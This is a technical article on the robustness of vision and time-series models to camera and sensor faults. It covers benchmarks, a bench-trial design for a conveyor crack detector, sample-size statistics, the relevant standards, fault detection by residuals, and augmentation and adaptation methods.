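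The averages over all manual settings are also somewhat suspect. From the darkest to the brightest combination, exposure time grows 250-fold, light through the aperture about 10-fold and amplification 64-fold, a combined factor of roughly 160,000. Many of these photographs must be nearly black or nearly white, and no sensible installer would choose the settings that produced them. The automatic column is closer to what a camera would deliver in use. Its poor result on the screen may be partly due to the dark room, since a camera that averages brightness over a dark surround will overexpose the bright screen, but Baek and colleagues did not test this.

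These sets also show that accuracy gains on simulated corruptions don't always carry over to real cameras. One training recipe with heavy digital distortions raised ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 6 points on ImageNet-C but lowered it by about 1 point on ImageNet-ES.

Neither set provides much evidence about cracks in steel. A crack is visible because light falls into it and reflects off its edges, and a flat picture has no such edges. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen doesn't reproduce how light interacts with solid objects. Both sets also come from a single camera model, in a still room with a clean lens.

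### Tests on industrial cameras

In real industrial pictures, lighting has a smaller average effect, but the effect is very uneven. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product. One test set has the same lighting as the training pictures. Another, according to its publisher MVTec, shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so harder objects cannot explain a difference in results between the two sets.

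*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports how well seven methods outline defects on both sets. The score, F1, combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the method marked.

| Method and product | Training light | Mixed light |
|---|---|---|
| SuperADD, average of all eight | 57.4% | 54.4% |
| EfficientAD, average of all eight | 15.4% | 8.0% |
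| SuperADD, fabric | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| RoBiS, fabric | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| SuperADD, sheet metal | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| SuperADD, cans | 11.6% | 0.4% |

Cans and sheet metal are both shiny, but the change of light barely affected the method's results on sheet metal and eliminated the little success it had on cans. This is probably because some of the defects on the cans are fine scratches that even people can barely see. A hairline crack may be more like the can defects than the sheet metal ones. The mixed set also contains some pictures taken in the training light, so the loss under new light alone is probably larger than the table suggests.

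Averaging over lighting conditions also hides differences in performance. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports one detector's results separately for each condition. Overexposure slightly improved its ability to tell defective products from sound ones, while another condition lowered one version's score by 6.7 points. Under a third, the version whose performance dropped less at finding defective products dropped more at outlining the defects. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) provides 120 images of each specimen, taken from different angles and under different lights, which allow finer tests of this kind.

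Reports from working factories are less informative about errors than one would hope. Bestari and Zulfa (2026), in *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11 on Raspberry Pi*, installed a camera and a small computer in a cement plant to detect tears and holes in a conveyor belt. The detector found 73% of the defects in their validation images. In the plant, they measured 30 to 40 frames a second, a delay of 70 to 90 milliseconds, a processor temperature of about 55 °C and no lost frames. They noticed that dust on the belt and lens sometimes made the system miss small punctures, but they give no error rate for the plant. The trial is therefore useful evidence that the equipment kept running, but it doesn't show how often the detector was right.

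*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection system disturbed by reflections of overhead lamps on metal and glass. The engineers rearranged the lamps, fitted a polarising filter and added training images taken under the new lighting, after which one module came close to 100% on its validation set. That figure applies only to that inspection cell, and a cell with different lamps would need its own test.

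### When the camera is a different one

An average can also hide disagreement between devices. Cidon and colleagues tested five phones that had similar accuracy but often failed on different pictures. They define instability as the share of scenes that at least one device gets right and at least one other gets wrong. To check whether the phones' processors caused it, they ran the same network on the same stored files on five phones, and only 0.64% of the answers differed. The cause seemed to be how the phones decoded JPEG files, because the differences disappeared with PNG files, which are lossless. This result may not hold for today's quantised models on specialised chips, but repeating the check takes only an afternoon.

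*From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) trained classifiers on photographs of the retina from a Canon camera and tested them on photographs from a Nikon. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC barely changed for diabetic retinopathy, from 0.940 to 0.946, but fell from 0.864 to 0.690 for eye damage from high blood pressure. The camera hardware may not be the only cause of this drop, because the two sets of photographs came from different patients, and 18.6% of the Nikon photographs were of inadequate quality compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones, mostly because of poor framing.

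Tang's results show that a model chosen for its score on one camera can be the wrong choice for another. In grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, the classifier that did best on Canon pictures scored 0.692 on them (1 is perfect agreement with the specialists) but 0.527 on Nikon pictures. Another classifier scored slightly lower on Canon pictures, at 0.662, but reached 0.716 on Nikon pictures.

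Moving a camera can harm detection more than replacing it. In *A Multi-Camera Vision-Based Approach for Fine-Grained Assembly Quality Control* (2025), a detector trained on images from an assembly station's top camera found 32% of the objects in the bottom camera's images and 3.5% of those in the middle camera's.

### A trial for the conveyor camera

A trial of the bracket sorter could start on a bench (all figures in this example are illustrative). The developers mount the camera, the computer and their dustproof box over a short belt, and run the same 60 cracked and 60 sound brackets past the camera under every condition. Reusing the brackets rules out differences in the metal as the reason for any change in the sorter's answers.

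- Heat: they put the whole assembly in a temperature chamber at −10, 20 and 40 °C with the network running, and wait until the sensor's own temperature settles, which can take an hour. They check the focus at both extremes.
- Vibration: they record the movement of the real mount with an accelerometer and replay it on a shaker, using the longest exposure that the camera's automatic control allows. Cracks should lie in several directions.
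- Dust: they spread dust from the hall on the cover in measured steps.
- Interference: they run the hall's motor drives and its welder next to the camera cable, and count lost rows as well as wrong answers.

A white card and a black card are enough to measure the dust if the exposure is fixed and the readings are proportional to light. Suppose the white card reads 200 and the black one 5 through a clean cover, and 220 and 64 through a dusty one. The difference has shrunk from 195 to 156, so the dust lets through 156/195, or 80%, of the light. That dimming alone would lower the black card's reading from 5 to 4, so the other 60 is haze. The simulation can use these two numbers directly, so that its severity scale corresponds to measured dust.

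Four causes at three levels each give 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen runs are enough to cover every pair of levels:

| Run | Temperature | Dust | Vibration | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold | None | None | None |
| 2 | Cold | Some | Normal | Motors |
| 3 | Cold | Heavy | Worst | Motors and welder |
| 4 | Mild | None | Normal | Motors and welder |
| 5 | Mild | Some | Worst | None |
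| 6 | Mild | Heavy | None | Motors |
| 7 | Hot | None | Worst | Motors |
| 8 | Hot | Some | None | Motors and welder |
| 9 | Hot | Heavy | Normal | None |

A tenth run should set all four factors to their worst level, a combination the first nine runs don't include. The brackets take only a minute, so nearly all the time goes into heating and cooling. Putting three cameras from different production batches in the chamber together therefore adds little time, and the instability between them can then be calculated. A few runs with the mount tilted by a degree or two would show how precisely an installer has to align it.

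The second stage takes place in a hall that supplied no pictures for training or tuning, because the network may have learned the look of a particular belt in the halls that did. The choice of camera position can reduce this risk. *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (2026) describes a frontal position chosen partly because the background would then look similar in the laboratory and in the warehouses. If only one hall is available, testing in a different season or on a second belt is a weaker substitute.

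In the field, it is hard to know which brackets are actually cracked. Workers who recheck the reject bin will find the false alarms but none of the missed cracks. To find out how many cracks the system misses, the team can put known cracked brackets on the belt and count how many reach the good pile, or examine a random sample of the good pile with dye that seeps into cracks. Using known brackets takes much less work per crack, since cracks are rare in the good pile, but only the random sample can include kinds of cracks that nobody thought of. The team should save the sensor temperature, exposure time and firmware version with each picture, because failures will be hard to explain without them.

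### How many brackets a claim needs

Suppose the system misses each cracked bracket with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To claim a miss rate below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 cracked brackets without a single miss. Any miss raises the price:

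| Misses in the trial | Cracked brackets needed to claim less than 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

The team has to set the size of the trial in advance. If it keeps adding brackets until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The conveyor network would fail this test because it misses 2% of cracks even with a clean lens, or about 60 in 3,000. A more realistic claim is that it misses no more than about 3%, which 16 misses in 800 cracked brackets would support. If one bracket in a hundred is cracked, 800 cracked ones pass in about eleven hours, but somebody would have to check all 80,000 brackets by other means to find them. Sending the same 60 brackets with known cracks past the camera 13 times gives almost the same count for far less work. This tests the camera well, but it hardly tests how the network handles a variety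 of cracks, because it uses only 60 brackets.

Counting frames instead of brackets is the easiest way to fool oneself. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames take 100 seconds and show 200 brackets, of which about two are cracked. Frames of the same bracket mostly succeed or fail together. If each bracket appears in *m* frames and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is

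$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 15 frames per bracket and a correlation of 0.9, 3,000 frames are worth about 220.

The same problem occurs over longer periods. All the brackets inspected in one afternoon share the same dust, temperature and camera. A perfect score on 3,000 cracked brackets in the week after a cleaning supports a claim only about freshly cleaned lenses. If the lens is dusty for a tenth of the year, the earlier miss rates of 2% (clean) and 40% (dusty) give a yearly rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. For a claim about dust, each independent trial is a whole cycle from one cleaning to the next. Thirty cycles without a serious failure are still consistent with a failure in up to 10% of cycles, and with monthly cleaning they take two and a half years. No field trial of reasonable length can settle this alone, which is why the bench runs with measured dust matter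 so much.

### What the standards and the law ask

ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Developers following it identify the system's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, then work to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations. They can test the known situations directly, but they have to search for the unknown ones, for example through long drives or randomised simulation. Developers must set and justify their own acceptance criteria, and the standard gives no universal failure rate.

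ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data used to train and test it, the evidence that it meets those requirements, and monitoring once the vehicle is in use. Neither document applies to a conveyor, but the split into known and unknown hazards is easy to apply to one. The bench trial covers the known hazards, and testing in the held-out hall is meant to find unknown ones.

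Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, which plainly includes a failing sensor. Providers may use backup systems and fail-safe plans, among other means, to achieve this. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but the article sets no minimum.

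These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A camera that only sorts brackets is probably not high-risk, but one that stops a press when a hand gets too close could be, depending on how product-safety law treats the machine.

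## Models that read sensors other than cameras

The motor that drives the conveyor belt has sensors too. Suppose they measure its casing temperature, the surrounding air temperature, its electric current and its vibration. Each sensor produces a stream of numbers, which engineers call a channel (unrelated to the channels inside a CNN). One model might search these channels for signs of a worn bearing. Another might use them to estimate the temperature deep inside the windings, where no sensor fits. This second task is called virtual sensing.

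### Seven ways a reading goes wrong

In this table, the casing's true temperature, *x*, rises from 50 to 54 °C over five readings. The sensor reading is *y*, and *t* numbers the readings from 0.

| Fault | Formula | Readings (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | *y = x* | 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 |
| Offset | *y = x + b*, with *b* = −4 | 46, 47, 48, 49, 50 |
| Gain error | *y = ax*, with *a* = 0.9 | 45.0, 45.9, 46.8, 47.7, 48.6 |
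| Drift (speeded up) | *y = x + ct*, with *c* = −0.5 | 50, 50.5, 51, 51.5, 52 |
| Added noise | *y = x* + a random number | 51.8, 49.1, 53.6, 52.2, 51.5 |
| Spike | *y = x + m* at isolated moments | 50, 51, 97, 53, 54 |
| Stuck value | *y = s*, a constant | 50, 51, 51, 51, 51 |
| Dropout | No reading | 50, 51, –, –, 54 |

The causes of camera faults also cause faults in other sensors. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues list these faults by type of sensor in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*. Long exposure to heat can make a resistance thermometer drift by several degrees a year. Shock can crack the crystal in an accelerometer, which lowers its gain. Published gain factors for sensors that read low range from 0.3 to 0.7. Vibration can work a wire loose, causing dropouts. A detaching cable may first produce a quickly fading oscillation, which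 a model could mistake for a knock. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) simulates a detaching cable this way.

Dirt mostly changes a sensor's gain. In *Laboratory Evaluations of Correction Equations with Multiple Choices*, the response of two sets of airborne-particle sensors cleaned on site changed by 19% and 24% over a year and a half, while that of an uncleaned set changed by 110%. The difference is large, but three sets give only weak evidence of the effect's exact size. Gas sensors can drift through ageing alone. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) cites a data sheet that specifies a maximum gain drift of 5% a year for an electrochemical sensor.

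Electrical problems can cause almost any of the seven faults. Strong stray magnetic fields add noise to some position sensors, and short circuits can produce spikes. *Sensor Faults* (Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan) shows an accelerometer whose noise rose when its supply fell below 5 volts. Interference on a data link usually causes a dropout because the receiver discards messages that fail an integrity check (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017, *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks*).

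Sharma and colleagues also measured how often spikes, noise and constant readings occurred in four real deployments. Faults affected less than 0.01% of readings in one six-month dataset and close to 20% in a three-month dataset. The count excludes offsets and other calibration errors, because readings with those errors still rise and fall normally.

### What one bad channel does to a model

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, introduced MuViS-C, a benchmark of virtual sensing with faulty inputs. It extends *MuViS* (2026), which tests the same tasks with healthy sensors. Its nine datasets come from six domains:

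- Air quality: two sizes of particle pollution, from weather and other pollutants
- Wearables: heart rate, from sensors on the wrist
- Batteries: remaining charge, from current, voltage and temperature
- Chemical plants: one concentration, from 33 variables of a simulated plant
- Motorsport: a racing car's sideways speed (three datasets)
- Road vehicles: tyre temperature

The model receives a window of 20 to 512 successive readings from every channel and estimates one number. Brandt and colleagues standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then corrupt one channel at a time, at 20 severities *s* from 0.05 to 1, with a maximum disturbance of three standard deviations. If the casing temperature has a standard deviation of 6 °C, the largest offset is 18 °C and the smallest is 0.9 °C.

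In the next table, *x* is the standardised reading and *u* runs from 0 to 1 across the window. The last column shows each model's error under the fault divided by its error with healthy sensors, averaged over all models and datasets.

| Failure mode | Reading at severity *s* | Error growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | 3*s* | 1.92 |
| Offset | *x* + 3*s* | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | *x* + 3*su* | 1.55 |
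| Noise | *x* + random, standard deviation 3*s* | 1.55 |
| Gain error | *x*(1 + 2*s*) | 1.46 |
| Curved drift | *x* + 3*su*² | 1.45 |
| Growing gain error | *x*(1 + 2*su*) | 1.29 |
| Spikes | *x* + random, up to ±3, on up to 30% of readings | 1.19 |
| Hard saturation | Cut off at ±3(1 − *s*) | 1.13 |
| Soft saturation | Keeps 40% of any excess over that limit | 1.07 |

The drift rows are a poor guide to a sensor that drifts over months, because the benchmark's drift starts and finishes within a single window. Such slow drift is nearly constant within one window, so the offset row is a better guide. The benchmark's gain errors only enlarge a signal, so they don't represent a cracked accelerometer, which shrinks it.

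#### Which models held up

Brandt and colleagues tested six models. XGBoost and CatBoost are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The other four are neural networks. ModernTCN uses convolution, xLSTM-Mixer passes information from one reading to the next, PatchTSMixer mixes short segments of the signal, and TST is a transformer, which compares all the moments in the window with each other.

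TST was also trained in three ways meant to make it more robust. ISensD blanks out random channels during training. PGD trains the model on inputs with small changes calculated to increase its error. F2F first teaches the network to reconstruct corrupted channels, then trains only its output layer for the actual task.

| Model | Error, healthy sensors (best = 1) | Error under faults (best = 1) | Error growth |
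|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 1.40 | 2.11 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| TST | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| TST with F2F | 1.60 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| TST with ISensD | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| TST with PGD | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.25 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate with working sensors, but its error more than doubled under faults. The trees did well without special training. One likely reason, which the benchmark does not test, is that a tree only compares a reading with fixed thresholds, so once a false reading has passed the last threshold, a larger one does not change the tree's output.

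All three training methods reduced TST's error growth but made it less accurate with healthy sensors. ISensD had a larger error than plain TST under faults, so its smaller growth mostly reflects its larger error with healthy sensors. The comparison also slightly favours these methods over the trees, because F2F trained on blanked channels, offsets and noise, and the researchers tuned PGD on similar faults, while the trees were not trained or tuned on any. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

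Averages over nine datasets obscure large differences between them. On heart rate, ModernTCN's error grew from 2.4 to 5.3 beats a minute, still far below XGBoost's error with every sensor healthy (9.5). On tyre temperature, it grew from 2.4 to 11.4 degrees, whereas always guessing the average temperature would give an error of about 8.3. Every model did worse than such a guess under at least one fault. A ranking of models for a virtual sensor on the conveyor motor is therefore not worth much unless it is measured on that motor's own data.

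#### More than one bad channel

MuViS-C's main limit is that only one sensor fails at a time, while a hot cabinet or a weak power supply can disturb several at once. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to half the channels together, and all of them in the missing-data tests. Their models forecast air pollution, wind-turbine power, transformer readings and road traffic.

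Accuracy on clean data again predicted robustness poorly. On the traffic data, the model with the lowest clean error had the second-largest growth in error, after Chronos-2, a large pretrained model used without further training. PGD reduced error growth on the pollution and wind-turbine data but increased it on the traffic data, where missing and stuck readings did the most harm. The two benchmarks share some authors, so their agreement is not fully independent. *TS-Fault* (2026) reports that the forecaster with the second-lowest clean error performed worst under faults.

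### Why a wrong value can look normal

The usual first defence is a range check, which rejects readings outside fixed limits, say 0 to 90 °C for the motor casing. This catches a spike to 200 °C, but *Tureis* (2026) points out that a stuck value can lie inside the expected range. A sensor stuck at 50.4 °C will pass the check every time.

Sharma and colleagues flag a sensor as stuck when the standard deviation over a window of readings is exactly zero. This works if a healthy sensor's readings always vary a little. But a working thermometer that rounds to half a degree may give the same reading for an hour, and a stuck sensor's readings still vary if noise enters the circuit after the stuck part.

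Slow drift is even harder to detect. If the casing sensor's readings drift down by 0.5 °C a week, a reading of 50 °C takes nearly two years to reach the lower limit. A limit on the rate of change doesn't catch the drift either, because the casing warms faster than that every morning.

A control system can mask an error in its own sensor. Suppose a heater holds a tank at 60 °C using a sensor that has drifted to read 5 °C low. The controller heats the tank until the sensor reads 60, so the display shows a steady 60 °C while the tank is at 65 °C.

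### Predicting one sensor from the others

Detecting such a value requires a second source of information. Jesus and colleagues distinguish hardware redundancy, extra sensors for the same quantity, from analytical redundancy, which uses known relations between different quantities. Comparing two identical thermometers can reveal a disagreement, and a majority vote among three can overrule a faulty one, but each thermometer adds expense and takes up space.

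Analytical redundancy checks a sensor against others already installed. PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* describes how this works in nuclear plants. Software uses the plant's other measurements to predict what a sensor should read, then calculates the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, called the residual. This is appealing because, according to a report by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, manual calibration cost $900 to $2,000 per channel, and fewer than 5% of the channels turned out to need maintenance.

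For the conveyor motor, the heat released in the windings grows with the square of the current *I*. With illustrative figures, a fit to data recorded just after calibration might give the expected casing temperature under a steady load as

$$\hat T=T_{\text{air}}+2.5\,I^2,\qquad r=T-\hat T$$

where *T* is the casing reading and *r* is the residual. Suppose healthy residuals have a standard deviation of 1 °C and the alarm limit is 3 °C either way. The casing sensor sticks just after 08:00.

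| Time | Air | Current | Expected | Reading | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 10 °C | 4 A | 50.0 °C | 50.4 °C | +0.4 |
| 10:00 | 11 °C | 4 A | 51.0 °C | 50.4 °C | −0.6 |
| 12:00 | 12 °C | 5 A | 74.5 °C | 50.4 °C | −24.1 |

The check misses the fault at 10:00 because the true temperature has hardly moved, and it can only detect the fault when the load changes. With the drift of 0.5 °C a week, the average residual reaches the limit after six weeks. An alarm that accumulates small residuals could react sooner.

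The same delay appeared in tests on heating and cooling data from a real building. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) added a slow drift of 2.5 °C to one sensor over two days. Its basic check learned how the channels normally vary together and flagged readings that broke the pattern. It flagged only 111 of 1,032 faulty samples, all towards the end, though this count slightly understates the method's performance because the early samples contained almost no error. A version that used knowledge of how the equipment works detected the drift on the first day.

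The NRC report stresses that the prediction model needs clean training data that covers the conditions in which it will be used. If the sensor had already drifted when the developers fitted the model, the error would become part of the predictions used in the check.

#### Finding the faulty part

A large residual does not identify the faulty part. At 12:00 the casing sensor might be stuck, or the current sensor might be reading high. A positive residual might mean that the motor's cooling fan has failed and the sensors are right. A second current measurement, such as the one inside the motor's drive, would help distinguish these cases.

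Balaban and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish sensor faults from mechanical faults in an aircraft-type actuator. They recorded real mechanical faults on a test rig and added simulated sensor faults to the data. The network was trained at a low load and tested at about twice that load. Overall, false alarms stayed within 5% and missed faults within 4%. When a sensor's gain was only slightly wrong, however, the network detected a fault but failed to identify it in up to 29% of cases.

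A system can replace a faulty sensor's channel with that channel's training average. ISensD, which was unimpressive in the main MuViS-C test, handled this replacement best. Its error grew by only 3%, compared with 72% for plain TST, because its training had included blanked channels. It also had the lowest error overall, but on heart rate it was off by 13.2 beats a minute, compared with 8.2 for ModernTCN. These results assume that the faulty sensor has been correctly identified.

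### A fault that every channel shares

The residual check relies on the other channels being right. Suppose the casing and air sensors are both thermocouples. A thermocouple measures only the temperature difference between its tip and a reference point, so the electronics add the temperature of the reference point, which a separate sensor measures in a shared connection box. Suppose this separate sensor then starts to read 15 °C too low.

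| | True value | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 20.0 °C | 5.0 °C |
| Current | 5.5 A | 5.5 A |
| Casing | 95.6 °C | 80.6 °C |
| Casing temperature expected from air and current | 95.6 °C | 80.6 °C |
| Residual | 0 | 0 |

The motor is above its 90 °C limit, but the reading passes the range check, and the residual is exactly zero because both values in the subtraction contain the same error. A virtual sensor for the windings would receive two wrong inputs that are consistent with each other.

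Sensors that share no electronics can also go wrong together. If contact with the measured substance causes drift, sensors exposed to the same substance will probably drift at similar rates, according to *automatic drift correction through nonlinear sensing*. Fitting three identical gas sensors side by side in a dusty duct may therefore add little protection against drift.

According to the NRC report, comparing identical channels cannot detect such common failures, but models that use different quantities can. The motor example shows that different quantities are not enough if they depend on the same part, because at least one input has to be unaffected by the fault. Here a cheap thermometer with its own electronics, on the far side of the hall, would read 20 °C while the air channel reads 5 °C.

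## Reducing failures through training, adaptation and camera settings

Developers who know which faults harm a model can train it on more varied images before installation, let the device adapt it to the images it receives, or change the camera's settings so that the sensor delivers better images. Training adds no computation in the field, and developers can test the finished model before installing it. Adaptation can respond to faults that nobody foresaw, but the model on the device is then no longer the one they tested. Only a change to the camera or its lighting can save detail that the sensor would otherwise lose, such as a crack in overexposed metal.

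### Training on altered pictures

Adding the expected blur or noise to the training pictures helps with those exact corruptions, but often with little else. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, cite experiments in which networks trained on some kinds of blur failed on others. Their own method uses a wide variety of mild alterations, none of which resembles the corruptions in the test. For each training picture, it works as follows:

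1. Draw three random chains of one to three operations each, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of grey levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original picture.
3. Average the three results with random weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* that add up to 1.
4. Blend this average with the original in a random proportion *m*.

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

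Applying many operations in a row would soon make a picture unrecognizable. Blending keeps the result close to the original while producing a wide variety of pictures.

The method makes two such mixtures of every picture, and the network should give all three versions the same answer. If *p*, *p′* and *p″* are the probabilities it assigns to the classes for the original and the two mixtures, and *M* is their average, the training penalty is

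$$L(p,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac13\left(KL[p\,\|\,M]+KL[p'\,\|\,M]+KL[p''\,\|\,M]\right),\qquad KL[p\,\|\,M]=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

*L* penalizes wrong answers on the original picture. The remaining term penalizes disagreement among the network's predictions for the three versions, and *λ* sets its weight. Suppose the network gives the label "cracked" a probability of 90% for the original and 60% and 30% for the two mixtures. The average is 60%, the three *KL* terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and the disagreement is their mean, 0.137. It would be zero if the network gave all three versions 90%. Training therefore favours features that survive the alterations.

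On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, AugMix cut the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. None of the 15 test corruptions had appeared in training.

Developers should look at a sample of the mixtures before they use the method on hairline cracks. If a crack is 30 grey levels darker than the metal, *m* is 0.5, and three equally weighted chains each move the crack somewhere else, the mixture contains the crack at 15 levels and three fainter copies at 5 levels. That is probably useful training for a dusty lens. But reducing a picture to four grey levels would give the crack (140) and the metal (170) the same value. If little of the original is then blended back in, the network trains on a picture labelled "cracked" that shows no crack.

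### Noise modelled on the sensor

The standard way to simulate noise is to add equally strong Gaussian noise to every pixel, but a camera's noise depends on brightness, temperature and amplification. The physics of the sensor gives a better model:

$$\text{noise in grey levels}=\frac{\sqrt{S+D+r^2}}{g}$$

*S* is the number of electrons that light releases in the pixel, *D* is the dark charge, *r* is the readout noise in electrons and *g* is the number of electrons per grey level. For example, a camera might have a readout noise of 12 electrons, 40 electrons per grey level and negligible dark charge.

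| Light | Noise on metal (170) | Noise in a shadow (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.1 levels | 0.6 levels |
| A sixteenth, amplified 16 times | 9.5 levels | 5.2 levels |

Average brightness is the same in both rows, but grain that is harmless by day could hide a faint crack in the evening. No single strength of Gaussian noise reproduces these four numbers. Developers can measure *g*, *r* and the dark charge on their own camera, add the corresponding noise to raw readings and keep the hot pixels in fixed places. They need to test how much this improves on plain Gaussian noise, using pictures taken with a warm camera or in dim light. The test should also include pictures taken through a dusty lens, because dust lowers contrast and training on noise can make a network worse on low-contrast pictures.

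### Training on real captures

Baek and colleagues compared digital alterations with real photographs from their screen-and-camera set-up, ImageNet-ES. They retrained ResNet-50 on a small set of ImageNet pictures. In half of the runs, they replaced half of the pictures with photographs of them on the screen, leaving out photographs too distorted to identify. Every run also used ordinary cropping, resizing and flipping.

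| Added to the training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on real camera variation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple colour and tone changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Simple changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real captures | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Real captures and simple changes | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| All of these | 57.9% | 53.7% |

DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights. The recipe mentioned earlier combines it with AugMix, and that recipe's gain on simulated corruptions did not carry over to real ones. Real captures alone added 6.2 points on real variation. Using everything at once gave the best score on ImageNet-C but did worse on real variation than the captures alone, and it lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 86.0% to 84.0%.

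The 1.3-point loss is a weak reason to avoid AugMix, since it comes from brief retraining on few images. Baek and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 fully trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which correctly classified 53.3% of the images taken with automatic exposure, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary version. They also list a larger pretraining set for that model, so the gain may not come from augmentation alone.

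The gain from real captures is more convincing, but it was shown only for a known camera. The training and test photographs showed different pictures at mostly different settings, but they came from the same camera, screen and room. This matters little for the conveyor, because the developers know which camera they will install. They can collect labelled pictures from it in a bench trial with known brackets. If they train on those pictures, they need to hold some brackets out so that the trial can still serve as a test.

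### Pretraining and the RoboSense results

Developers can also start from a network that someone else has pretrained on a much larger dataset. Baek and colleagues' results include three networks of about the same size, which makes the effect of pretraining easier to see.

| Network | Pretraining pictures | Accuracy with automatic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B (88 million parameters) | About 1.2 million | 60.1% |
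| OpenCLIP-b (87 million) | 2 billion, with captions | 66.3% |
| DINOv2-b (90 million) | 142 million, selected for quality and variety | 74.5% |

DINOv2-b did best despite training on a fourteenth as many images as OpenCLIP-b, so the number of images is not all that matters. In the tests reported in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), robustness did not reliably increase with the size of the model or its training data, and large models gained little for the computing they need. The extra computing matters less when the device runs only a small network distilled from the large one, as with DINOv3-S.

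Training choices also seemed to matter more than model size in a 2025 robotics competition with 143 teams (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *The RoboSense Challenge*). In one track, vision-language models answered questions about driving scenes from images damaged by blur, bad weather and other corruptions. The 7-billion-parameter baseline scored 43.5%. The winning team scored 61.0% with an 8-billion-parameter model, ahead of two entries with 72 billion parameters (58.6% and 58.1%). The winners left the part of the model that processes images unchanged and trained the rest in two stages, first on answers that a larger model had generated and then on a balanced set that included corrupted images.

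Kong and colleagues conclude that better training procedures often improved results more than minor architecture changes did, but the entries differed in too many ways to prove this. The winners also combined several models by vote, and a small computer beside a camera could hardly run them all. On multiple-choice questions about what was in the final test's scenes, the winners scored 53.1%, against 78.6% for the baseline, a weakness that is not visible in their average score.

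A navigation track offers a cleaner comparison because one team kept the baseline's architecture. During training, the team blacked out random rectangles in the depth images to imitate people blocking the robot's view. The robot reached its goal in 65.2% of the final test runs, compared with 54.0% for the baseline. In the preliminary round, the team had beaten the baseline by only 1.6 points.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

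A network with batch normalisation can go wrong because its stored averages no longer fit the pictures, and a device can correct this without labels or retraining. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, run *n* recent pictures through the network, measure the new mean *μₜ* and variance *σₜ²* of each channel, and mix them with the stored values *μₛ* and *σₛ²*:

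$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

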